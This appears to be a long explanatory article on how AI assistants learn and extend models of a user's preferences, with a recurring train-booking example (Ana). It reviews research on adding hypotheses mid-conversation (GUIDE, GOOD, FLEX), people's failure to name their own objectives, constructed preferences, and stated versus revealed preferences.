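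Ana's assistant can do the same with the six choices that made her look erratic, in which she chose the fast train for four evening journeys and the cheap one for two daytime journeys. It adds the hypothesis that she values an hour at €10 and considers arriving after 22:00 as bad as losing €40. It gives this hypothesis a starting probability of 5%.

| Hypothesis | Probability of the six choices | Belief before the addition | Belief after the addition |
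|---|---|---|---|
| An hour is worth €30 | 0.0066 | 17% | 5% |
| An hour is worth €10 | 0.0001 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Ana chooses at random (β = 0) | 0.0156 | 82% | 24% |
| An hour is worth €10, and late arrivals count | 0.44 | none | 71% |

The new hypothesis rises from 5% to 71% without any new answers. The ratios between the old hypotheses haven't changed, and random choice is still almost five times as probable as an hour worth €30. Yet the assistant's view of Ana's time has reversed, because most of the probability now belongs to a hypothesis in which an hour is worth €10. To reinterpret Ana's choices, the assistant must have stored them along with the arrival times of the trains on offer, not just the conclusion that she is erratic.

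Going back over old evidence is also risky, because a hypothesis invented to explain six choices will usually explain them well. Suppose the four evening journeys fell on odd dates and the two daytime ones on even dates. A language model might propose that Ana always takes the fast train on odd dates and the cheap one on even dates. Under this hypothesis the six choices were certain, so its probability would rise to 52% against the three old hypotheses even if it started at 1%.

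If the true hypothesis is on a standard Bayesian learner's list, the learner's predictions almost certainly become correct in the end. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that this may never happen under Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule for adding hypotheses, because false hypotheses that fit the past can keep arriving and taking a share of the probability. The guarantee holds again if the additions eventually stop. To secure it in general, Sterkenburg and de Heide limit the starting weights and treat each new hypothesis as if it had given past observations the same probability the learner did. The new hypothesis then gains weight only by predicting later observations better.

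In Ana's case, this would leave the late arrivals at 5%. The assistant could then ask her to choose between trains that differ only in arrival time, but it would need six answers in favour of the earlier train to get above 71%. That is a lot of questions about something her old choices already supported. But the theory about odd dates would probably fail at the first or second new journey.

Both papers take the new hypotheses as given and leave open who proposes them. In recent systems, a language model does.

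### How GUIDE adds a dimension

Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, describe a system that enlarges its model in the middle of a conversation. It recommends investment portfolios from a catalogue that records features such as risk, fees and volatility. GUIDE calls its considerations *dimensions*. Each one is a list of catalogue features with a loading λ, which is positive if more of the feature is better and negative if less is better:

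score on a dimension = (sum of λ × feature value) / (sum of the sizes of all λ)

For example, the dimension "risk tolerance" has loadings of −1 on risk level, −0.9 on volatility and +0.6 on bonds, among others, so a high weight on it favours cautious portfolios, despite the name. GUIDE keeps 200 complete sets of candidate weights, each with a probability that rises or falls with the user's answers.

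A conversation begins with a *discovery phase* of at least two turns, which GUIDE uses only to identify the dimensions it needs. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, compares what the user writes with every existing dimension and lists any ideas that match none of them. Suppose GUIDE worked with train timetables, and Ana wrote that she wanted something cheap but hated arriving at night. Her wish for something cheap would match the price dimension, but her dislike of arriving at night would become a hint. The language model would use that hint to propose a new dimension and the timetable features that measure it.

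The program admits the proposal only if it passes three tests:

- It must refer to at least one feature that the catalogue records. Arrival time is in the timetable, so Ana's late arrivals pass.
- It must cover a feature, or a direction of a feature, that no existing dimension covers.
- Its features must not work against each other. A dimension that rewarded both early arrival and late departure would probably fail, because trains that arrive early tend to leave early.

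These tests keep out empty, redundant and contradictory dimensions, but they don't establish that the user cares about the ones that pass. GUIDE tracks whether the user cares with a separate confidence score for each dimension, which goes up when the user confirms the dimension is important and down when they deny it. If the score gets too low, GUIDE sets the dimension aside.

GUIDE bases the new dimension's starting weight on the weights of existing dimensions, in proportion to how many features each shares with the new one. It rescales the weights only when it scores portfolios, so adding a dimension does not change the ratios between the old weights.

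When further proposals are expected to yield little information, GUIDE starts a *calibration phase*. It asks the user to choose between two portfolios, to say which of two dimensions matters more, or to confirm a rule, picking whichever question has the highest expected information gain after some corrections. In this phase it also starts using data on similar people from a survey of American investors, because using it earlier would have steered the search towards the average investor's concerns. The language model keeps looking for missing dimensions in the background, and if it finds one that passes the tests, the conversation returns to discovery.

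GUIDE also keeps an unaltered log of all answers. It replays this log whenever it replaces unlikely sets of weights with new ones, so answers given before a dimension was added should still count towards that dimension's weight.

Ana's preference also shows why GUIDE needs rules as well as weights. A weight on arrival time would make 19:00 worse than 18:00, although she doesn't mind either. A rule can set the limit at 22:00, and it can be strict or just count against later trains. GUIDE relaxes a strict rule if the user's choices keep violating it, as Ana's would on days when her sister meets her. To learn the exception itself, GUIDE would need a conditional rule and data on when her sister is at the station.

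### Five simulated investors

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE with five invented investors, played by Claude Sonnet 5. Each had hidden preferences, and every method had to find the best of 75 portfolios for them. There were 50 runs per investor, each with 15 turns. After every turn, the researchers measured the *regret*, which is how much worse the recommended portfolio was for the investor than the best one available. They summarised each method's progress as

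share removed per turn = (regret after turn 1 − lowest regret) / (turn with the lowest regret × regret after turn 1)

A method that removed all of its initial regret by turn four would score 0.25. The table compares the full system with two simpler versions that asked only for choices between two portfolios. All three used the survey data.

| Investor | Comparisons, no discovery | Comparisons and discovery | Full GUIDE |
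|---|---|---|---|
| Young, aggressive | 0.198 | 0.237 | 0.316 |
| Mid-career, balanced | 0.100 | 0.245 | 0.246 |
| Retired, conservative | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0.112 |
| Sustainability-minded | 0.014 | 0.244 | 0.248 |
| Globally diversified | 0.034 | 0.281 | 0.128 |

Discovery helped most with the last two investors, whose concerns were less usual. One wanted sustainable investments as well as good returns, and the other wanted to spread money across many regions. Without discovery, GUIDE made almost no progress with either. Discovery added little for the retired investor, who cared about safety and a steady income.

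The two versions without discovery were also confident in wrong answers. Both settled on incorrect values for how much a balanced portfolio mattered to the mid-career investor. With discovery, the estimates overlapped with the true value.

The full system was not always the best. For the globally diversified investor, it reduced regret less than half as fast as the version that only asked for comparisons. The summary measure also does not reflect what happens after regret reaches its lowest point. Averaged over all five investors, the full system's regret fell to 0.038 by turn 5, then rose to 0.081 by turn 15. The simpler version with discovery ended at 0.027, and the version without discovery ended at 0.081, so by the last turn the full system had lost the whole benefit of discovery. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that questions of a type GUIDE had not used for a while looked informative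 but worsened estimates that were already good. In normal use, GUIDE would stop when its recommendation settled, but in the test it had to continue for all 15 turns.

OPEN, the earlier system with ten fixed features, did much worse in this test, with a regret of 0.455 after 15 turns. A language model had made up those features without looking at the portfolios, so the difference in regret could come as much from basing dimensions on real data as from adding them during the conversation.

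The investors' hidden preferences were always weights on features in the catalogue, so GUIDE could build every dimension it was missing. The test doesn't cover concerns for which the catalogue has no data.

### Concerns that the catalogue does not record

Timetables don't include the unlit path between the station and Ana's flat. If Ana wrote that she disliked the walk home, the language model might propose a dimension called "safe walk home". The proposal would fail the first test because no recorded feature measures the safety of the walk. GUIDE would discard it and log the reason, so that a developer could find it and add the missing data. Until then, the model could propose the same dimension every time Ana mentioned the walk, and it would fail again.

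The language model could also link the walk to arrival time, which is recorded. That dimension would pass and would seem right for a while. But if the assistant then learned that Ana avoids arriving after 22:00, it might book her a December train that arrives at 18:00, when it is already dark.

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes a method with a similar restriction. A language model searches example decisions for dimensions that the conversation has not settled, such as the sweetness of a drink. It can propose a dimension only if the options in at least one example differ in it, so it would never produce a question about sweetness if every drink on offer were equally sweet.

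A language model can add a missing consideration by writing code to measure it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that does this for robots. If someone tells a robot not to spill coffee on their laptop, GPT-4o judges whether the robot's current features already account for the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It then looks for a broader intention and may extend the feature from laptops to all electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant. FLEX uses the complaint only to decide which features matter, and learns how much they matter from demonstrations.

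The last two steps were necessary. The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, a method from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) that can only add features. They tested the robot's behaviour in a simple grid world, on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). ALGAE scored 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature. It scored 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow, and also when the robot lacked one feature and had another that was irrelevant.

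If Ana complained about arriving at 23:30, a system like FLEX could extend the complaint to all late arrivals. It could also wrongly infer that she dislikes travelling in the evening, because it relies on the language model's estimate of what people usually mean. Two or three test decisions about trains that arrive at 20:00 would reveal this mistake. Code can also combine recorded data in new ways, such as to work out whether a train arrives after sunset. That would fix the December booking, but the assistant would still lack data on which streets have lamps.

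### Reasons instead of lists

The ALGAE researchers found that a language model asked directly what might matter tended to name many irrelevant features. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), language models instead compare two items at a time and explain each verdict. A statistical model then identifies which features in these explanations account for the verdicts. This method recovered the relevant features significantly better than asking directly did, even when the model asked was GPT-5.4 with a high reasoning setting, and the resulting features overlapped less.

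In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) also begin with reasons, and they test their method on real people. A language model wrote reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condensed those reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. In experiments with 450 and 449 participants, a preference model that used these dimensions predicted new choices better. Letting participants correct what the model had inferred from each of their choices improved the predictions further.

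The method uses these same ten dimensions for everyone and fixes them before the first question. For moral dilemmas, films and wines, the dimensions captured only about 14 to 17% of the variation between options, as measured in a language model's internal representation. Much of the rest is probably irrelevant to anyone's choice. But the rest could easily include a concern that only a few people have, and a participant who corrects the weights cannot add an eleventh dimension for it.

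### Goals as sentences

Ma and colleagues, whose system keeps a list of possible goals in plain language, avoid the problem of the catalogue altogether. They start from the *assistance game*, a mathematical model in which a person and a machine both work towards what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. In the standard version, a fixed quantity θ describes the person's preferences, and the machine infers θ from what the person says and does. The designer has to specify in advance which values θ can take. If the preferences consist of a goal, the reward is 1 when the state *s* of the world satisfies that goal and 0 otherwise.

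Ma and colleagues replace the single θ with a set that can change from one moment *t* to the next:

standard game: reward = r(*s*, θ)

open-universe game: reward = r(*s*, {θ*ₜ*¹, θ*ₜ*², …})

The reward is now the number of current goals satisfied. The rules for how the world changes also have to describe how the set of goals changes, since the person can add, drop or reword goals. The name comes from earlier models of worlds with an unknown number of objects, such as a shop whose stock is unknown.

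Nobody can solve this game exactly, because a goal can be any sentence. The researchers' method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), uses language models to approximate each step, and they don't claim that it finds the best solution or converges to one. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals, including goals that the person has only implied. It then takes these sets in pairs and judges which fits the conversation better. GOOD acts on the sets that win most of their comparisons, drops those that keep losing and can ask the person about the rest.

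An earlier version, described in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) by Ma, Qu and colleagues, checks more explicitly whether its list of goals is missing something. A language model plays a person with each goal on the list in turn, then a person with no particular goal, and the system calculates how probable the user's words would be in each case. If the list contains "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles" and the user asks for something refreshing, the words are most probable for the person with no particular goal, so the system looks for new goals. This extra option serves the same purpose as Wenmackers and Romeijn's catch-all, but unlike theirs, it makes predictions.

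If Ana told GOOD that she disliked the walk home from the station, GOOD could immediately add the goal "avoid walking home in the dark", even if no data existed. It could then ask her about it, avoid the 18:00 train in December or suggest a taxi. GUIDE could not do any of this with a concern it had rejected.

### How well the sentences work

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD with simulated users in grocery shopping, household robotics and programming. In every area, at least one configuration of GOOD did as well as or better than systems that worked from the whole conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost. Because they tried several configurations, this is weaker evidence than if they had tested only one and it had done as well. The differences were smallest in grocery shopping, where many baskets would have satisfied the user.

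Human raters had been less impressed by the earlier version. Thirteen people judged its shopping baskets and 19 judged its household actions, and neither group rated it significantly higher than a version that kept no list of goals. It did beat a version that had a list but asked a language model to pick the most likely goal from it.

In a smaller experiment, the answers to 30 multiple-choice questions served as candidate goals. When the correct answer was among the candidates, GOOD's pairwise comparisons found it every time, while asking a language model directly succeeded in 56 to 63% of cases. When a language model had to generate the candidates, GOOD's accuracy dropped to 33%, about the same as every other method. Better ranking therefore can't make up for a missing candidate, even when a candidate can be anything expressible in language.

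### What the sentences can't express

GUIDE can calculate how probable each set of weights is because it starts from a defined distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule. With sentences, it is unclear what the starting distribution should be. "Avoid late trains", "be home by ten" and "don't walk in the dark" overlap in meaning but are not quite the same. Suppose a language model phrases one idea in four ways and a rival idea in only one. If the system gives all five sentences the same probability, the first idea gets 80% and the rival gets 20%.

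GOOD's measure of certainty can also rise when the system has learned nothing new about the person. Each set of goals starts with one point for it and one against, and each comparison it wins adds two points for it. After three wins out of three, the set has seven points for and one against. Its average is then 0.875 and its variance 0.012, which meets GOOD's thresholds of 0.85 and 0.02 for acting on it. But all three comparisons may rest on the same remark by Ana, and further comparisons would lower the variance even if she said nothing more.

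Without reliable probabilities, the system also can't calculate how much information a question would provide, so it has to rely on the language model's judgement to choose questions.

A list of goals written as sentences doesn't show how much each goal matters relative to the others. Suppose Ana's goals are "keep it cheap" and "don't arrive late", and she has to choose between a cheap late train and an expensive early one. Each train satisfies one goal, so the open-universe game defines them as equally good, whether the difference in price is €5 or €200. GUIDE would estimate a weight for each dimension from her choices, so it could tell a €5 difference from a €200 one.

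An assistant could combine the two approaches, although neither group of researchers has tested this. It could store Ana's remark about the walk home as a sentence and use the timetable to learn how much she would pay to arrive before ten. Until it had data on the path, it would ask her before booking any train that arrives after dark.

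## Can people name what the system is missing?

GUIDE, GOOD and FLEX add a consideration once the user has said something that points to it. If Ana never mentions late arrivals, all three have little evidence that late arrivals matter to her. Her assistant could ask her to list everything that matters to her when she travels, but this only helps if people can produce reasonably complete lists.

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested this with decisions people knew well. In their first study, business students imagined they still had to choose an MBA programme and wrote down every objective relevant to the choice. They then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as location or the range of electives, and ticked those that mattered to them. Finally, they marked which of these they had already written down in some form, and ranked the ten most important.

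The 62 students who followed the instructions ticked 13.6 objectives on average. They had named 6.0 of these themselves and recognised the other 7.6 only when they saw the list. Of these students, 71% had left out at least one of their five most important objectives, and 10% had left out the most important one.

The students may have missed objectives because they didn't try very hard. Bond and colleagues reply that, if so, those who wrote the least should have recognised the most on the list, and they found no such pattern. This is weak evidence, because conscientious people may both write more and tick more. Their third study addressed effort more directly. Students looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, received a reminder halfway through, and could ask other people for ideas. They still named fewer than half of the objectives they later ticked.

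| Decision | Participants | Objectives named unaided | Objectives recognised only on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme (already chosen) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive MBA programme (already chosen) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship (still open) | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In the second study, participants ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which objectives they had come up with themselves. This time 35% had missed their most important objective, and 79% had missed one of their top five.

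The lists were probably even less complete than these figures suggest, because participants generously matched their own words to the master list. One treated "provides an enjoyable environment" and making good networking contacts as the same objective.

Keeney had seen something similar as a consultant to Seagate Software in the 1990s. He interviewed 12 executives about the company's objectives for about an hour each, prompting them with topics such as customers and shareholders. Together they named 39 specific objectives, which the managers agreed represented what the company wanted. Each executive had named 14 of them on average. This is weaker evidence about personal preferences, since an executive may leave some of the company's goals for colleagues to mention.

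Bond and colleagues conclude that models built from the considerations people report will often lack important ones.

### Did the list suggest the objectives?

Bond and colleagues think it unlikely that participants had already named everything they cared about and ticked more objectives only to look thorough. The answers were anonymous, and people would probably not give high ratings to objectives they had ticked for show. On a scale from 1 to 9, the internship seekers rated the objectives they had recognised at 6.8 on average, close to the 7.4 for those they had named. They gave only 2.9 to mentoring other employees, a bogus objective the researchers had added to the ratings, and 4.7 to improving communication skills, which only five people had ticked.

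The bogus objective's low rating is a good answer to the charge of showing off, and it shows that participants read the items carefully. It doesn't show that the objectives they ticked had mattered to them before they saw the master list, because the bogus objective wasn't on that list and nobody had ticked it. The list may still have given people new ideas. Someone who reads "is with a company whose culture I identify with" may sincerely find this important from then on.

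Ana also gives up nothing by rating an item highly. She might tick "a window seat" and rate it 7, yet never pay a euro extra for one. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that overlooked objectives lead to worse decisions. A ticked item therefore gives an assistant a good hypothesis to test against Ana's choices, but the rating doesn't yet show how much the item matters to her.

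### Getting people to name more

Bond, Carlson and Keeney followed up with *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), in which they looked for the causes of these omissions and ways to reduce them. They first asked students who had listed their objectives for buying a poster why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said in one way or another that they had focused too narrowly, and 36% said they hadn't thought enough.

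The researchers also looked for narrow thinking in the data from 2008. They sorted the master list into four categories and, for each participant, ranked the categories by how many objectives the participant had named in each. In the first study, the top category contained 2.60 named objectives on average, compared with the 1.84 expected if categories made no difference. The bottom category contained 0.58, compared with an expected 1.36. But because the researchers ranked the categories by the same number they were comparing, the top one would come out high and the bottom one low even if people forgot objectives at random. If someone has 14 relevant objectives, spread almost evenly over four categories, and six come to mind at random, the fullest category would contain 2.5 of them on average and the emptiest 0.6, which is very close to what the researchers found. The students' own explanations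 are better evidence of narrow thinking than this analysis.

Three experiments tested ways to help people name more of their objectives. In the first, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then saw category headings, such as personal objectives after graduating, and added an average of 4.5 more, which they rated about as important as the original ones. They might have added some of these without the headings, just because they had a second chance to list objectives.

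In the next experiment, 158 MBA students therefore had only one attempt. Those with category headings listed 12.7 objectives on average, compared with 9.2 for those without help. Both groups then recognised another 7.9 on the master list, so the headings had made the lists more detailed but not more complete.

A third group saw four sample objectives first, which seems to have done harm. After a correction for the four they were given, these students listed 10.5 objectives, not significantly more than the students without help. They then recognised 10.8 that they had missed. Memory researchers have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. Three of the four samples also concerned reputation or rankings, which may have kept the students thinking about prestige.

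In the last experiment, 295 students first listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship. The researchers then gave each student one of six requests. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones are just as important.

| Request | Objectives added, on average | Participants who added any |
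|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning alone raised the number of additions fivefold. Higher targets raised it further, but headings made no significant difference once people had read the warning. Overall, participants rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9), so the extra objectives don't seem to be padding.

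An assistant that ends an interview with "Is there anything else?" is using the least effective request in the table. It would do better to let Ana write her own list first, tell her that most people leave out about half, and ask for a specific number of additions. Bond and colleagues suggest aiming to double the list. The assistant can then offer headings, but they must cover more than it already models. For example, "getting home from the station" might remind Ana of late arrivals, but "cost" won't. Ready-made lists and examples should come last, because seeing them first can narrow her thinking.

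### Does the preference exist before the question?

These remedies assume that Ana already has preferences she hasn't yet named. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Knowing What You Want*, call this an article of faith among researchers who study values. On this view, people have reasonably well-defined opinions, even if they have never put them into words, and a careful question can bring those opinions out without changing them.

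Slovic (1995) argues instead, in *The construction of preference*, that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them, rather than reading them off a "master list" in their heads, particularly in important, complex and unfamiliar decisions. He illustrates this with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic compares constructed preferences to the third umpire's pitches.

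His main evidence is that two ways of asking the same question can produce opposite answers. In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers compared two bets, played with chips worth 25 cents each:

- The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

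Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and about half of the gamblers chose each. They then stated the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one, contradicting their earlier choice.

Slovic attributes this to the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually too little. When they choose, the probability of winning counts for more. The effect also appears outside gambling. In one experiment, 67% of respondents chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer but cost less. Other respondents filled in a missing number, such as the cost of one programme, to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

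The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the psychologists' experiments and designed their own to avoid them, but still found these reversals. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets where people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. This suggests that people can develop stable preferences through experience. Ana may have developed them for the train she takes every week, but probably not for her first night train to Vienna.

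*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, 2006) takes a position between the two extremes and holds that people construct specific preferences from more basic values. Ana may always have wanted to feel safe at night and to avoid wasting money. But until someone asks her how many euros arriving before ten is worth, there may be no answer.

### How a question creates the preference it reports

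Suppose the assistant asks Ana, "How much extra would you pay to arrive before ten?" The answer has to be an amount of money, so she thinks about prices and says €15. If the assistant instead shows her a train that arrives at 21:30 and another that arrives at 23:30 and costs €40 less, she notices the late hour and picks the earlier train. She values an early arrival at €15 when asked for a price, but at €40 or more when choosing between trains.

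More questions of the same form wouldn't settle this. Ana answers consistently within each form, so the assistant would become increasingly certain of a figure around €15 if it only asked for amounts, and equally certain of a much higher one if it only showed her trains. The conflict appears only if the assistant uses both forms. For bookings, her choice between trains is probably the better guide, because it resembles the decision the assistant will make for her.

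A question can also introduce a consideration the person didn't have before. Suppose the assistant asks whether Ana would like a seat in the quiet carriage. She has never thought about it, but it sounds pleasant, so she says yes. The assistant stores "prefers the quiet carriage" and books it from then on. Ana gets used to it, and a year later she would be annoyed to sit anywhere else. The note is now correct, but only because the assistant's question led her to form the preference. If the quiet carriage costs €8 more per trip, she now pays extra for something she hadn't missed.

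Researchers who accept the constructive view still see a use for asking. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who survey the value of environmental goods should work as architects, helping to build a defensible answer, rather than as archaeologists uncovering one that already exists. For Ana's assistant, this could mean showing her what she would have to give up for a preference, and asking again on another day before treating her answer as settled.

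The assistant also has some evidence from before it asked its questions, so the questions can't have influenced it. Before anyone asked Ana about arrival times, she took the fast train on four evenings and the cheap one on two days. If a newly stated preference also explains old choices like these, it probably already existed in some form. If her old choices show no trace of it even though she had chances to act on it, the question may have created it.

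### When the person has to learn something first

Some questions are hard to answer because the person doesn't know enough. A first-time hiker, for example, can't say how deep the tread on a boot should be. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) adopts a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature. People can state a preference about a *search feature*, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For an *experience feature*, they need to see examples first. For a *credence feature*, they first need an explanation, such as how two fabrics differ.

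The researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features. For each feature, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. After seeing examples, they stated a preference in 85% of cases, and after an explanation, in 75%. Apart from gender, no feature drew the same kind of response from everyone, so an assistant can't rely on one fixed list of features to explain. The researchers counted any stated preference as a success, but didn't check whether participants would stand by it or whether the explanation had swayed them.

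Saracay and colleagues then built COSHOP, a benchmark in which AI agents advise simulated users on clothes, films and books. Each simulated user has a target item that a real person bought or rated highly. At first, the user knows only a few of the features that make this item right. Depending on the type of feature, the user learns about others when the agent asks about them, shows a suitable example or explains them. After up to five exchanges, the agent searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the user picks one based on the features they know by then.

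Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but the user ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time when the preferences had to emerge in conversation. None of the five models tested brought out more than 54% of a user's preferences on average in any of the three domains. None of them explained technical features unprompted, so preferences about features that required an explanation remained unknown. GPT-5.2 got 57.0% of items right when it could learn everything by asking, but 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations. It used one in five of its questions to confirm something users had already said clearly.

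Newer models have since replaced these five, but the researchers also found a remedy that doesn't depend on the model. The agents often showed examples, but described them by the features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these with complete descriptions from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini brought out 61% of preferences instead of 44%, and its accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. If Ana's assistant shows her a train, it should therefore include the arrival time, the number of changes and the station, even if she has only asked about the price. Giving the agents the user's past ratings produced no such improvement.

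The benchmark probably makes some preferences harder to learn than they are in reality. The researchers classified features statistically, by comparing each user's purchases with the whole catalogue. As a result, a book's author counted as a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, although most real readers can name authors they like without an explanation.

COSHOP also simulates the construction of preferences only in a limited sense. The target item is fixed before the conversation begins and determines all of the user's preferences. The agent can affect whether the user becomes aware of a preference, but not what the preference is. An agent that pushed real shoppers towards expensive fabrics might lead them to form preferences they wouldn't otherwise have had, and COSHOP can't measure that.

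### Instructions or choices?

If people struggle to put their preferences into words, an assistant might do better to rely on their choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared stated preferences with choices by having 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Participants could look at their choices while writing, had to spend at least a minute on the instructions, and could earn a bonus that depended on how well the agent chose.

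The researchers then gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the 13 choices and another the instructions. Each predicted what the person would choose in 13 new lotteries:

| Information given to the agent | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

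People's instructions improved predictions by six percentage points over knowing nothing, and their choices improved predictions by nine. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as the choices weren't too easy. When Claude wrote instructions based on someone's choices, these did almost as well as the choices. Language can therefore express most of what the choices reveal, but people struggle to find the right words. Their instructions also averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's.

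Instructions worked least well for people whose choices departed most from expected utility theory. For example, someone may prefer a certain prize to a gamble on a bigger one, but switch when the chance of winning each prize shrinks by the same factor. Each additional pattern of this kind lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent given instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent given choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more dimensions and so are harder to describe, while their choices reflect every dimension even if no one names it.

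The agent given participants' choices did better for 46% of them, the agent given their written instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. About three-quarters of participants therefore conveyed their preferences at least as well by choosing as by writing, while 55% did at least as well by writing.

Participants also decided which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that turned out better, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants greatly overestimated the difference between the agents, but the 56% result doesn't necessarily show poor self-knowledge. The agents differed by an average of three percentage points, less than half a choice out of 13, so luck must often have determined which one did better, and even someone with excellent self-knowledge could not have predicted that reliably.

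The experiment also favours choices because a lottery consists only of prizes and probabilities, and participants saw all of them, so nothing relevant was missing from the data. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones. But Ana's choices between trains depend on things no timetable contains, such as the unlit path near her flat. Thirteen more choices might show the assistant that something is wrong with its model, but Ana could tell it what is wrong in one sentence. An assistant needs both choices and statements, and it has to decide which to believe when they conflict. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of such conflicts, while GPT-5.4 followed them in 49%.

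### Agents that people helped to build

An assistant can also show people its model of them and let them correct it. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) tried this with 12 people in the UK, on home energy use. Each filled in a survey about their values, personality and household, and a language model turned the answers into a description. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected and added to the description. They then responded to three scenarios and compared their answers with those of an agent based on the description. If the two differed too much, the language model revised the description and the agent tried again.

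This brought out considerations the survey had missed, including health conditions, caring responsibilities and one participant's willingness to be cold for the sake of beautiful windows. Participants also toned down flattering statements, for instance about how environmentally responsible they were. By the end, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

Fell then had participants and agents respond separately to new scenarios. Some agents agreed with their participant on the direction of every answer, and others on almost none. The agents did best where most people gave the same answer, so knowing the individual mattered least. Some participants chose "neither", but no agent did, and the agents were more likely than participants to strongly support or oppose a proposal.

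One scenario proposed slower charging for electric cars when little renewable power was available. The interviews had not covered car charging, so the agents relied on general values and the benefits to the power grid. Participants who opposed the proposal worried about needing the car urgently. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. The agents had missed a consideration, and they filled the gap with what sounded reasonable instead of expressing uncertainty.

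Participants could not see this pattern because each saw only one agent. They had also watched that agent improve until it gave acceptable answers to the test scenarios. Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes besides this limited testing. People tend to accept general statements as descriptions of themselves, like things they helped make, and prefer answers that make them look considerate.

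Several participants also called their agent's answer better than their own, and one changed position after reading it. This participant had opposed automatic control of appliances, but now realised that their real objection was to control by outsiders. The agent may have helped the participant uncover a more precise preference, or it may have supplied one, and the interview can't show which.

The opposite also happened. One participant spoke against cheaper energy tariffs for households that struggle with their bills, and this view was added to their description. The agent then treated that single answer as a standing rule and opposed a proposal involving such tariffs in the later survey, but the participant was now neutral.

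Fell cautions that few people have settled views on energy tariffs, so their answers in the later survey are not a fixed standard for judging the agents. The study also had no comparison group of people whose agents were built without their help, so it can't show how much of the trust came from taking part. But the finding that the agents were more decisive and more alike than the people they represented doesn't depend on any single answer being right.

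If Ana's assistant shows her its profile of her and she approves it, her approval is weak evidence that the profile is complete. She can correct what is there and may remember a few things that are missing, but a fluent description will still seem right to her if it leaves out something she has never put into words. The assistant would learn more from her decisions in test situations that didn't come up while they wrote the profile.

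## How much do more answers improve a model of a person?

A profile can seem right to Ana and still be missing something. The assistant could try to fill such gaps by collecting more answers. If it knew her answers to hundreds of questions about her personality, finances and habits, it might be able to infer preferences that no question covered. Researchers have tested this idea with digital twins, and in the most comprehensive test, hundreds of answers improved predictions only slightly.

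*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,784 Americans with their digital twins in 19 new studies. These people had already answered 500 questions for the *Twin-2K-500* data set (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), on topics including personality, reasoning, attitudes to risk and purchases. This took them nearly two and a half hours, including a final session that repeated some of the questions. Each twin was the language model GPT-4.1, given all of one person's earlier answers and then asked the same new questions as that person. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. The researchers had registered these outcomes in advance, so they couldn't select the most favourable ones afterwards.

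### Two ways to be right about people

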